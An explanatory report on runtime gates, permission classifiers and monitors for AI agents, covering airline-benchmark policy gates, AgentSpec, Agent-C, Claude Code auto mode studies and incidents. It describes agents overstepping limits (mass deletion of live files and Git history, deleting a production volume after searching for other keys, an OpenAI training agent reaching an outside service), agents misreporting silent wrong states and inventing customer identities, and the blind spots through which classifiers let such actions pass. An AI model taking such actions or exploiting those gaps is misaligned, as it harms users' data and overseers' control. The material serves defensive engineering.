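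However, the mechanism is plausible. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, the developer had asked the agent to test fixes on a copy and leave the originals alone. Ten similar tasks had gone well. In the eleventh, the copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which are folders that point to another place on the disk, and the clean-up followed them into the live files. It also destroyed the history in the local Git repository, which might otherwise have served as a backup. The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. This warning was clear and reached the right person, but it came after the deletion. The clean-up was supposed to remove about 7,300 files and deleted about 55,550. A script that counted its targets first, and halted when the total was seven times too high, would have given the same warning before any files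 were deleted.

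## Policy checks before each write: the airline booking experiment

Railway's API deleted a volume because the request was well formed and carried a valid token. Many business tools similarly check that a booking or order exists, then make whatever change the caller requested. The rules about which changes are allowed are in a document that the model is supposed to follow. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong at a simulated airline, and how much a few short pieces of ordinary code can help.

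### Forbidden changes that look like successes

The airline is part of τ²-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for looking up, changing and cancelling reservations. At the end of each conversation, the benchmark compares the airline's database with the state that correct handling would have produced. The cancellation tool may check only that a reservation exists before marking it as cancelled, so it also carries out cancellations that the policy forbids.

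Reddy and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times each with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which succeeded in 74 of the 250 attempts. In 78 per cent of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The researchers call this a silent wrong state. The agent may tell the customer that everything has been settled, and an operator who reads the transcript sees an ordinary conversation.

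The agent also failed inconsistently. It succeeded in 29.6 per cent of all attempts, but only 8 per cent of tasks succeeded all five times. A second attempt might therefore have gone better, but a deployed agent normally handles a request once, and if it leaves a wrong state without reporting an error, nobody has a reason to try again.

### The cancellation gate

The remedy that Reddy and colleagues tested is a gate, which they define as a function:

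g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The harness runs the gate after the model generates a tool call and before the tool executes. The gate can read the database but not change it, and it doesn't call a model, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. If the gate rejects the call, the database stays unchanged and the model receives a short reason in place of the tool's result. If the gate itself crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call through, which makes the design fail-open.

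The cancellation gate checks the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. Suppose the airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, or later if they have a business fare or insurance, but never once they have started the trip. A simplified gate could look like this:

```
def cancellation_gate(tool_name, args, db):
    if tool_name != "cancel_reservation":
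        return ALLOW
    r = db.reservations[args["reservation_id"]]
    if any(segment.flown for segment in r.segments):
        return REJECT("part of this trip has been flown")
    if db.now - r.booked_at <= hours(24):
        return ALLOW
    if r.fare == "business" or r.insured:
        return ALLOW
    return REJECT("over 24 hours old, economy fare, no insurance")
```

A customer booked an uninsured economy ticket on Monday morning. On Thursday morning she tells the agent that she booked it last night and wants to cancel. The model accepts her date and generates the cancellation call. The gate checks that no segments have been flown, calculates that the booking is 72 hours old, finds an economy fare without insurance, and rejects the call. Without the gate, the tool would have cancelled the ticket and reported success.

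Task 48 in the benchmark involves a similar deception. With gates, the agent handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, using gpt-4o-mini and the larger gpt-4.1. Without them, it succeeded in at most one of 16. Reddy and colleagues argue that better prompting can't help in such cases, because the model is mistaken about the facts, not the rule. That seems too strong, since the agent can read the same booking record as the gate, and a prompt could tell it to check the date there. They didn't test such a prompt.

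### What the gates changed

The main experiment used four gates. The other three covered changes to baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and any change to a record the agent had not yet read in that session.

| Attempts compared | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 50 tasks, 5 attempts each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| The same, repeated with 15 new attempts each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
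| First run, 26 tasks where a gate rejected a call | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| First run, 24 tasks where none did | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2, 50 tasks, 5 attempts each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain in the first run was 12.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 21 points, and the repeat gave almost the same result. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but both runs used the same 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and did not test them on held-out tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar requests could be smaller.

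If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly where they rejected something. It did. Success rose by 19.2 points on the tasks where a gate fired and by 5.0 on the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall result:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how often customers ask for forbidden things. On eight tasks chosen because they had many such requests, the gain in the same run was 30 points. An airline whose customers rarely ask for forbidden changes would see a much smaller gain.

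Although GPT-5.2 was a far stronger model, the gates still rejected writes it proposed in 43 of 250 attempts. On the 18 tasks affected, its success rate rose from 33 to 67 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the result for the small model, because nobody has repeated it and the confidence interval for the overall gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates also made GPT-5.2 do worse on three tasks where they fired.

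Most of the small model's failures remained after the gates were added. It failed 176 times without gates, and if the 78 per cent figure applies to those attempts, about 137 of the failures were silent. The gates produced a net gain of only 31 successes. A wrong final state doesn't always involve a forbidden write. An agent can move a customer to the wrong flight, which no policy forbids, or forget a change the customer requested, which leaves the gate no write to inspect.

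### One gate was always right and another almost never

Reddy and colleagues also checked whether each rejection was correct. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not make the same write, and incorrect if it did. This audit included a fifth gate, for basic-economy fares, that they left out of the main experiment.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked | Change in success when removed |
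|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

The baggage gate was as deterministic as the cancellation gate, but it consistently applied a mistaken rule, and 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong. In production, each of those 40 blocks would have kept the agent from helping a customer with a legitimate request. A team should therefore review a sample of rejections before it trusts a new gate, for example by letting the gate record its decisions for a week without enforcing them.

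All 161 of the cancellation gate's audited blocks were correct, which suggests an error rate below about 2 per cent by the 3/n rule of thumb. That rule assumes independent cases, though, and many of the blocks came from repeated attempts at the same tasks. The audit also leaves out forbidden calls that a gate let through, so it doesn't show what share of violations the gates caught.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but the last column fits that conclusion poorly. Removing the gate from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points, though the total gain was about 12, and removing the passenger gate, which made no errors, raised success by 4. Changes of a few points may be mostly noise here, or one gate may sometimes have blocked a call that another would have caught. The cancellation gate clearly stopped the most violations,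 but how much each gate added to success is less certain.

### Tools that already refuse

Two further tests show where such gates are redundant. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools already enforce many of the rules. For instance, a request to cancel a shipped order returns an error and changes nothing. Adding gates on eight of these tasks lowered successes from 40 in 64 to 37 in 64, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the drop came from a bug in one gate, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

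The second test used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where bad calls generally return errors. A gate that checked whether the requested tool existed never fired in 200 conversations. The success rate was 52.5 per cent without the gate and 51.0 per cent with it.

A retail agent may still need gates, because a tool may enforce one rule and ignore another. The retail cancellation tool checks an order's status, but other researchers have found agents breaking rules about customers' identities on the closely related retail tasks of τ-bench, the earlier version of the benchmark. A team has to check, for each rule, what each tool does when a call breaks it. If the team owns the tool, the best place for a missing check is usually inside it.

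In the airline experiment, only the model received the rejections. The gate stopped each forbidden write before it did any harm, but no person learned that the agent had tried to break a rule, and the agent kept running. On task 39, the gate repeatedly rejected the agent's writes, and the agent failed all five attempts. A harness could count rejections and hand the conversation to a person when the model proposes the same forbidden change twice. It should also report the totals to the operator, since a sudden rise in rejections may mean that a new prompt or model has made the agent worse.

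### The study in which blocking did not help

The airline result seems to contradict the earlier finding, from the survey by Dantas and colleagues, that blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions still left safe and correct completion below 5 per cent in most settings. Both percentages come from an experiment on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026).

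The guard was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. The experiment tested two small models, with 9 billion and 20 billion parameters. When the guard rejected an action, the agent could revise it, but after three rejections in a row the last version went through anyway. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 guarded conversations.

The guard did not cause the low rate of safe completion. The agents completed 0 to 2.6 per cent of tasks safely without a guard, depending on the model and the type of task, and 0 to 5.3 per cent with one. Overall success, safe or not, also hardly changed. In retail, the larger model completed 21.2 per cent of tasks without a guard and 21.5 per cent with a guard that had the shop's policy, and nearly all of those successes still involved a violation.

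Most violations were of a kind the airline gates did not address. In one conversation, a customer was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the lookup tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The benchmark counted this as a success because the final database was right, but Sah and colleagues counted it as a violation because the agent had made up the identity. Invented data accounted for over 93 per cent of the larger model's safety failures in retail.

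The report that a guard intercepted 94 per cent of forbidden actions is hard to reconcile with the finding that almost every successful conversation still contained one. Sah and colleagues describe the 94 per cent in one place as a share of actions and in another as a share of conversations, and it applies only to the larger model in retail. The guard and the later audit may also have counted different things. If the guard rarely recognised an invented postcode as a violation, both findings could be correct, but 94 per cent would then be a poor measure of how well the guard protected customers.

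The survey's explanation was other unsafe routes, but the original study puts more weight on agents getting stuck. After nearly 85 per cent of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and either repeated itself or stalled until it ran out of turns.

The two experiments therefore differ in what did the checking, what it checked for and what counted as success. Reddy and colleagues used code that compared a proposed write with a database record, while Sah and colleagues had a small model judge another copy of itself. Success in the airline experiment depended only on the final database, so an agent could skip a required identity check and still succeed. Some of the 42 per cent would probably fail the stricter test.

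The two teams agree more than their headline numbers suggest. Both found that a weak model often cannot recover from a rejection, and Sah and colleagues recommend replacing their guard with code. They propose a gate that rejects any customer or order number that has not already appeared in the session. This gate would have blocked John Doe. It would also use fewer tokens than their guard, since their guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the unguarded ones, while the airline gates made no extra calls to a model. But a dishonest customer could get past the gate by typing in a stranger's order number. To prevent that, a gate has to compare the order's owner with the person who logged in.

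### AgentSpec: triggers, checks and enforcement

Separate functions become difficult to manage once a company has dozens of rules, so researchers have designed small languages for writing the rules. In one of these, *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user regularly sends money to a son called Bob, but may also have a new colleague with the same name.

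```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the model proposes a transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient isn't family, the agent pauses until the user approves or refuses. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action instead, or prompt the model to reconsider. The rule is easy to read partly because `is_to_family_member` hides the difficult part, which is the code somebody still has to write to distinguish one Bob from the other.

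Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that their rules caught over 90 per cent of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run. In simulated household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous action tested. One rule let a robot pour water only onto objects listed as safe to wet, such as houseplants, which stopped it from pouring water onto a laptop. The completion rate for safe household tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

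The coding rules also flagged some harmless programs. The researchers inspected 333 flagged programs by hand and let 58 through, or about one in six, including all 24 that a rule about unsafe data loading had flagged. That rate of false alarms seems tolerable in a test made up of risky requests. On an ordinary working day, when most programs are harmless, false alarms could outnumber correct flags.

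### Agent-C: rules about order

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. An agent may read out the details of an order, for example, but only after the customer has proved who they are. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed a system called Agent-C for such rules. A slightly shortened version of their identity rule is:

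```
before(
    get_order_details(order_id=o), True,
    f: find_user_id_by_email(email=.*),
    output(f) == state(order_belongs_to(o))
)
```

The first line inside the brackets names the call that the rule restricts, and `True` means the rule applies to every such call. The second line names the call that must come first. The third line requires that the earlier call returned the same customer who owns the order. This comparison catches a real number from another customer's order, which a check for invented numbers would miss. Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

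Agent-C keeps a record of every call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates both the record and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then determines whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the model has to generate a different call. Agent-C can regenerate the faulty call from its start when the model's internals are accessible, but with commercial models it has to prompt the model again.

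Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the same τ-bench tasks as Sah and colleagues, and counted a task as a success only if the agent had also obeyed the rules. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, success in retail rose from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent in retail and from 42.0 to 43.5 per cent in the airline tasks. Their rules differed from those in Sah and colleagues' audit, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The results still make it very unlikely that 5 per cent is a general limit on safe completion.

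The benefit was greater when customers were trying to cheat. In 17 retail tasks written to test this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden plan 29 per cent of the time without Agent-C, and never with it. In one session without Agent-C, the model tried to send a refund to a PayPal account even though the customer had paid by credit card and the system prompt prohibited this.

Agent-C obeyed the rules in 100 per cent of tasks, while AgentSpec with Qwen3-32B obeyed them in 84 per cent of retail tasks and 79 per cent of airline tasks. Agent-C's perfect score is not very surprising, since a system that refuses every call its rules forbid will always obey those rules. The comparison also depends on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec's language. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C, 38.7 per cent against 35.8.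 Agent-C's stricter checks also lengthened the average task with that model to 480 seconds, from 333 with no guard.

The policy's rule that the customer must confirm a change before the agent makes it is weaker than it appears. Customers confirm in ordinary conversation, which the solver cannot interpret, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the model calls to record that the customer has agreed. The gate can prove that the model made this call before changing the order, but not that the customer agreed. A shop could fix this by having the customer press a button, so that its own software records the confirmation and the model cannot create one.

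### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved a limit on such systems well before language models could use tools. He showed that monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

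Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to record whether a file has been read. It starts in a state that permits everything, and reading a file moves it to a second state that permits everything except sending. The airline's rule against cancelling a trip that has begun has the same form. Several monitors of this kind can run together and enforce all of their rules, as the four airline gates did.

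Other rules fall outside this class. For example, no single step can break a rule that everyone must eventually get access to a shared resource, because anyone still waiting could get access later. Setting a maximum wait turns this rule into a safety property, since it is then broken when the time runs out. A ban on leaking information also falls outside the class, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only the run that happened.

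A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than stop the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also hold back a program's actions and insert actions of their own. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it doesn't change runs that already obey the rule. By that standard, their monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some rules that are not safety properties.

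*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this work to agents whose actions are irreversible. Its central result is that a gate in front of such actions can enforce exactly those safety properties whose history it can track, assuming it has correct answers to any factual questions in the rule. For example, the gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient by keeping a running total for each recipient and day.

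His example of a rule that a gate can't enforce is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the model proposes a payment, the gate has to allow or block it at once. If the gate allows it, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. Blocking it may stop an agent that was about to confirm. One of Ligatti's monitors could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived and then release both.

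An engineer can often avoid the problem by rewriting the rule as a safety property, such as "No payment without an earlier confirmation." If the second step has to come afterwards, as with a receipt, a single tool can make the payment and send the receipt, so the model can't do one without the other. A deadline also helps, although a gate can only stop further payments and alert somebody if the receipt is late. Similarly, if the model tries to end a conversation while a required step is outstanding, Agent-C ends the session with an error instead of a normal completion.

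Ray also shows why a record of an agent running without a gate doesn't reliably predict how it will behave with one. Two agents can behave identically until a gate blocks them, and then one may give up while the other tries something new. In Ray's tests, which used small models as gates, the stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five other attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. To learn how a gate will affect an agent, a team has to run them together, as Reddy and colleagues did.

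### Rules that resist encoding

The theory assumes that the gate can determine the facts a rule depends on, which is often the hardest part in practice. Ray gives three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. Code can enforce a daily spending cap and a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission. It can't reliably enforce a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. It can check the recipient against a list, but deciding whether an email contains personal information requires a judgement about meaning, which a program will sometimes get wrong. The next section covers gates that rely on a model's judgement.

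A rule may also depend on a fact the database does not contain. The simplified cancellation gate above lets any insured customer cancel, but travel insurance often covers only certain reasons, such as illness. The database contains the insurance policy but may have no evidence that the customer is ill. If the gate accepts whatever reason the model passes to it, a customer can get around the rule by lying to the model, which the gate was supposed to prevent.

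Translating a policy into rules can itself introduce errors, as happened with the baggage gate. Language models can do some of this work. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules for Agent-C from the policy document, an agent using them scored the same as one using rules written by people. OpenAI's o1 did less well with AgentSpec. Its rules caught 87 per cent of risky programs but prevented traffic violations in only five of eight driving scenarios. The policies in these tests were short and clear, and the prompts included worked examples for all but the driving rules. A company's real policy may contradict itself or leave cases out, and somebody must then decide what the rule should be before it can be translated correctly.

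Code can check part of many awkward rules and leave the rest to a person. For the insured customer, code can check that the policy was in force and that the trip has not begun, and reject the cancellation at once if either condition fails. If both hold, the harness can pass the medical certificate to a member of staff, who has to judge only whether it is genuine and covers the right dates.

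## Claude Code: who should approve a risky command

Passing the difficult part of a decision to a person helps only if they look at it. By default, the coding agent Claude Code used to ask its user before every file write and shell command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". But users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

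Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

In March 2026 Anthropic launched auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The classifier is a second language model with its own instructions. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, and Anthropic later made it the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can switch back to manual approval.

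### What the classifier reviews

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which Claude Code decides what to do with an action.

1. If the user or their company has written a fixed rule that allows the action, forbids it or requires a prompt, Claude Code applies that rule, with a few exceptions. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would allow the agent to run any code.
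2. Claude Code lets the agent read files, and edit those in the project folder, without a review. Some protected files, such as its own settings, are an exception.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

Anthropic exempted project edits because reviewing each one would slow down routine programming, and because programmers can inspect them later through version control.

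Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review. The classifier first answers only yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again, reasoning at length, and may clear the action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. The second stage also cleared some dangerous actions, raising the miss rate on a set of 52 real ones from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

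The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might contain a persuasive but mistaken argument for the action, or the results of tool calls, which might contain instructions an attacker has planted. As a result, it lacks facts the agent has. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot look up who owns that job, whereas the airline's cancellation gate could read the booking record. Anthropic has since filled in some of the missing facts. For example, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

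By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and more than twenty other kinds of action. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent that gets an authentication error and searches files for other keys. This resembles what happened at PocketOS, but PocketOS used a different product, and nobody has tested whether auto mode would have prevented the deletion.

A user can also add a restriction in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier treats it as a reason to block. But the classifier rereads the restriction from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove it. Yue believed this had happened to her approval rule. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed rule.

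### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and looks for another approach. Claude Code also notifies the user and adds the action to a list of recent blocks, whereas in the airline experiment only the model received the signal.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. A limit like this is necessary because the classifier can miss dangerous actions. If it missed 17 per cent of them, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts got through would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent's second approach is often safer than its first, but repeated blocks are still a good reason to involve a person.

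Nobody is available to approve a command during an unattended run, so in the original design Claude Code ended the run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This saves hours of work when the blocks were false alarms. It also makes failures harder to notice, because the agent may produce a normal-looking result after twenty attempts at something forbidden, whereas a run that ended early would be obviously incomplete. An operator who wants the older behaviour would need a separate program that counts blocks and stops the run.

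Claude Code denies an action if the classifier returns no verdict, so the gate fails closed. But until 3 November, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026), the user's main view showed nothing when the verdict was missing for an action by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts. The release that changed this also let developers make their own checks fail closed. Previously, if one of these checks crashed, the action went ahead.

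Claude Code has a separate rule for attempts to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In a terminal, it asks the user for approval and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such commands immediately. The agent can continue with other work.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic's main argument for changing the default is a comparison with what people do at a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

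The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. A tired reviewer therefore adds almost nothing to a working classifier. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

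The gap is too large to dismiss easily, but the study leaves out several things that matter to the choice. The testers had no data of their own at risk. A programmer connected to her company's live database has more reason to read a prompt and knows more about what the command would affect. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

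Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for either side of this experiment, and a gate that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably favours the classifier. In the earlier misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A study of ambiguous permission would test that weakness more directly.

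Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people may have used the two modes for different work. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower its percentage even if auto mode prevented no harm.

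### Why one test found 17 per cent and another 81

The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at roughly 9 to 30 per cent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much higher rate from the first independent test, and chance cannot explain the difference.

Claude Code received 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The wording ranged from explicit commands to hints such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each simulated system also contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. Of the agent's 253 changes, 142 affected something outside the user's request.

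| Changes | Unsafe | Unsafe but allowed | Miss rate | Safe but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, not reviewed | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's figure comes from the unreviewed edits. In this test, the project folder contained files that recorded the state of live systems, so editing one had the same effect as deleting a stored object or cancelling a job. Anthropic exempts edits because programmers can review them later, a reason that applies much better to source code than to such records. A team that keeps operational records in a project folder should move them or have another service enforce the rules on them.

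Even on the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70 per cent, and the design of the tasks explains much of this. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier would often have needed the list of jobs and their owners to tell them apart, but that list is in the tool results, which it doesn't receive. It seems to have relied partly on how broad a command looked, and so let through many precise commands aimed at the wrong target.

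The two tests also labelled dangerous actions differently. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues fixed the permitted targets in advance and counted every action that went beyond them. A language model applied those labels, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

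The 81 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, as Ji and colleagues say. More than two-thirds of the misses came from the file-deletion tasks, and without those the rate falls to 64 per cent. But the gate added little on this kind of work. The same agent completed 29.7 per cent of the tasks safely with permission checks turned off and 32.8 per cent in auto mode.

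Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on a later version, and the product has changed a good deal since April. The classifier now normally runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and has new default rules against deleting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Those rules cover much of what Ji and colleagues tested. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode before and after Anthropic made changes, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The attacks were synthetic, so the improvement may not carry over to an honest misreading of "my stale job". Ordinary edits in the project folder still skip the classifier.

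### People, classifiers and fixed rules

The case for human approval is strongest when the decision depends on something outside the conversation, such as whether a colleague still needs a branch. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In its engineering article on building auto mode, it conceded that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The study of testers doesn't contradict this, because it measured people working through a stream of mostly harmless prompts.

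Supporters of the classifier answer that few people review commands carefully for long. In the commentary *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, thezvi calls auto mode "not entirely safe" but much safer than turning off the checks, and points out that clicking yes without thinking isn't safe either. That seems the right comparison for most users. The main reservation is that nearly all the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of a related test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted text succeeded.

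Fixed rules avoid both tiredness and misjudgement, but they cover only some cases. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that forbid an action or require a prompt still apply in auto mode, before the classifier is involved. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that programmers write in Claude Code's instruction files with the product's built-in controls. By an automated estimate, the controls could enforce 16.6 per cent of the rules, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. A control can block a command or a file path, but it cannot inspect content, so it cannot enforce "never commit secrets".

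Many limits are never written down. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested four coding agents on harmless requests and found that the agents often have to infer what is off limits. In one scenario, the user asked for a tidy-up, and three of the four agents deleted an old configuration file. A general rule against deleting files wouldn't help, because deleting files is part of tidying up.

A company can combine these methods by writing fixed rules for the few actions it can name in advance, leaving ordinary commands to the classifier, and requiring a person's approval for irreversible changes to live systems. For the most damaging of these changes, it is safer still for the service that makes the change to require confirmation itself, as a hosting service could before deleting a volume.

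### What an approval is worth

An approval prompt that users always accept has silently failed as a safeguard. The log records that the agent asked and a person agreed, whether or not that person read the command. If something goes wrong, the log even suggests that the user authorised it.

A high approval rate doesn't prove this has happened, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. It is more useful to compare approval rates for dangerous and ordinary commands, which are about 86 and 97 per cent respectively in Anthropic's figures. These rates come from different groups of people, so they support only a rough illustration. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Approval multiplies the odds of danger by 0.86/0.97, or about 0.89, so roughly one approved command in 1,120 is still dangerous, a small reduction in risk for interrupting the user 1,000 times.

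Prompting the user only when the classifier blocks a command would make each prompt more informative. If ten out of 10,000 commands were dangerous, a classifier with a 17 per cent miss rate and a 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate would block about eight dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. The user would see about 48 prompts instead of 10,000, and about one in six would concern a real danger. The other two dangerous commands would run without a prompt. Auto mode sends most blocks back to the agent instead of the user, so its users see even fewer prompts.

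But showing fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful. Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. The prompt also has to give users information they can use to judge the command, such as the name of the database and whether a backup exists. In October, Claude Code stopped letting users approve a blocked call that they could not read in full on the screen, which was a small step in this direction.

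The approval must also come from a person. Until a release in June 2026, Claude Code could treat a message from a scheduled task or another program as if the user had typed it. The release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*, show that such messages could approve a pending action in auto mode, so a logged approval would not have been evidence that a person had agreed to the action.

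Users pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes its changes, and normally cannot edit the project until the user accepts. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, against 3 per cent of permission requests. This shows that they read plans and are willing to disagree, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because some rejections must be about style or missing features. A plan is written in ordinary language, and the user makes one decision about it before the work starts, when changing course is easy.

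But a plan covers only what its author foresaw. A plan for the PocketOS job would probably have mentioned routine work in staging, and the user could reasonably have approved it. The agent proposed deleting a volume only after it ran into an unexpected credential problem. An approved plan can even make things worse if a classifier treats it as consent for everything that follows. So when an irreversible action isn't in the plan, the harness should ask again and show the user that action by itself.

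## OpenAI's Control Room: from alert to halt

At 10:02 on 20 September 2026, a monitor at OpenAI raised a top-priority alert about an agent in a training run. The agent had reached an outside service from an environment that should have had no connection to one. A staff member acknowledged the alert at 10:05. The run ended at 12:34.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) is based on the company's incident report. The monitor raised the alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until somebody ended it by hand. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the one involved.

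No alarm went off at Replit or PocketOS, but in OpenAI's case a person received the alert within three minutes and the agent still kept running for two and a half hours. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system of the same name meant to make halting faster. According to OpenAI, the system tracks the model jobs in the company's research and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

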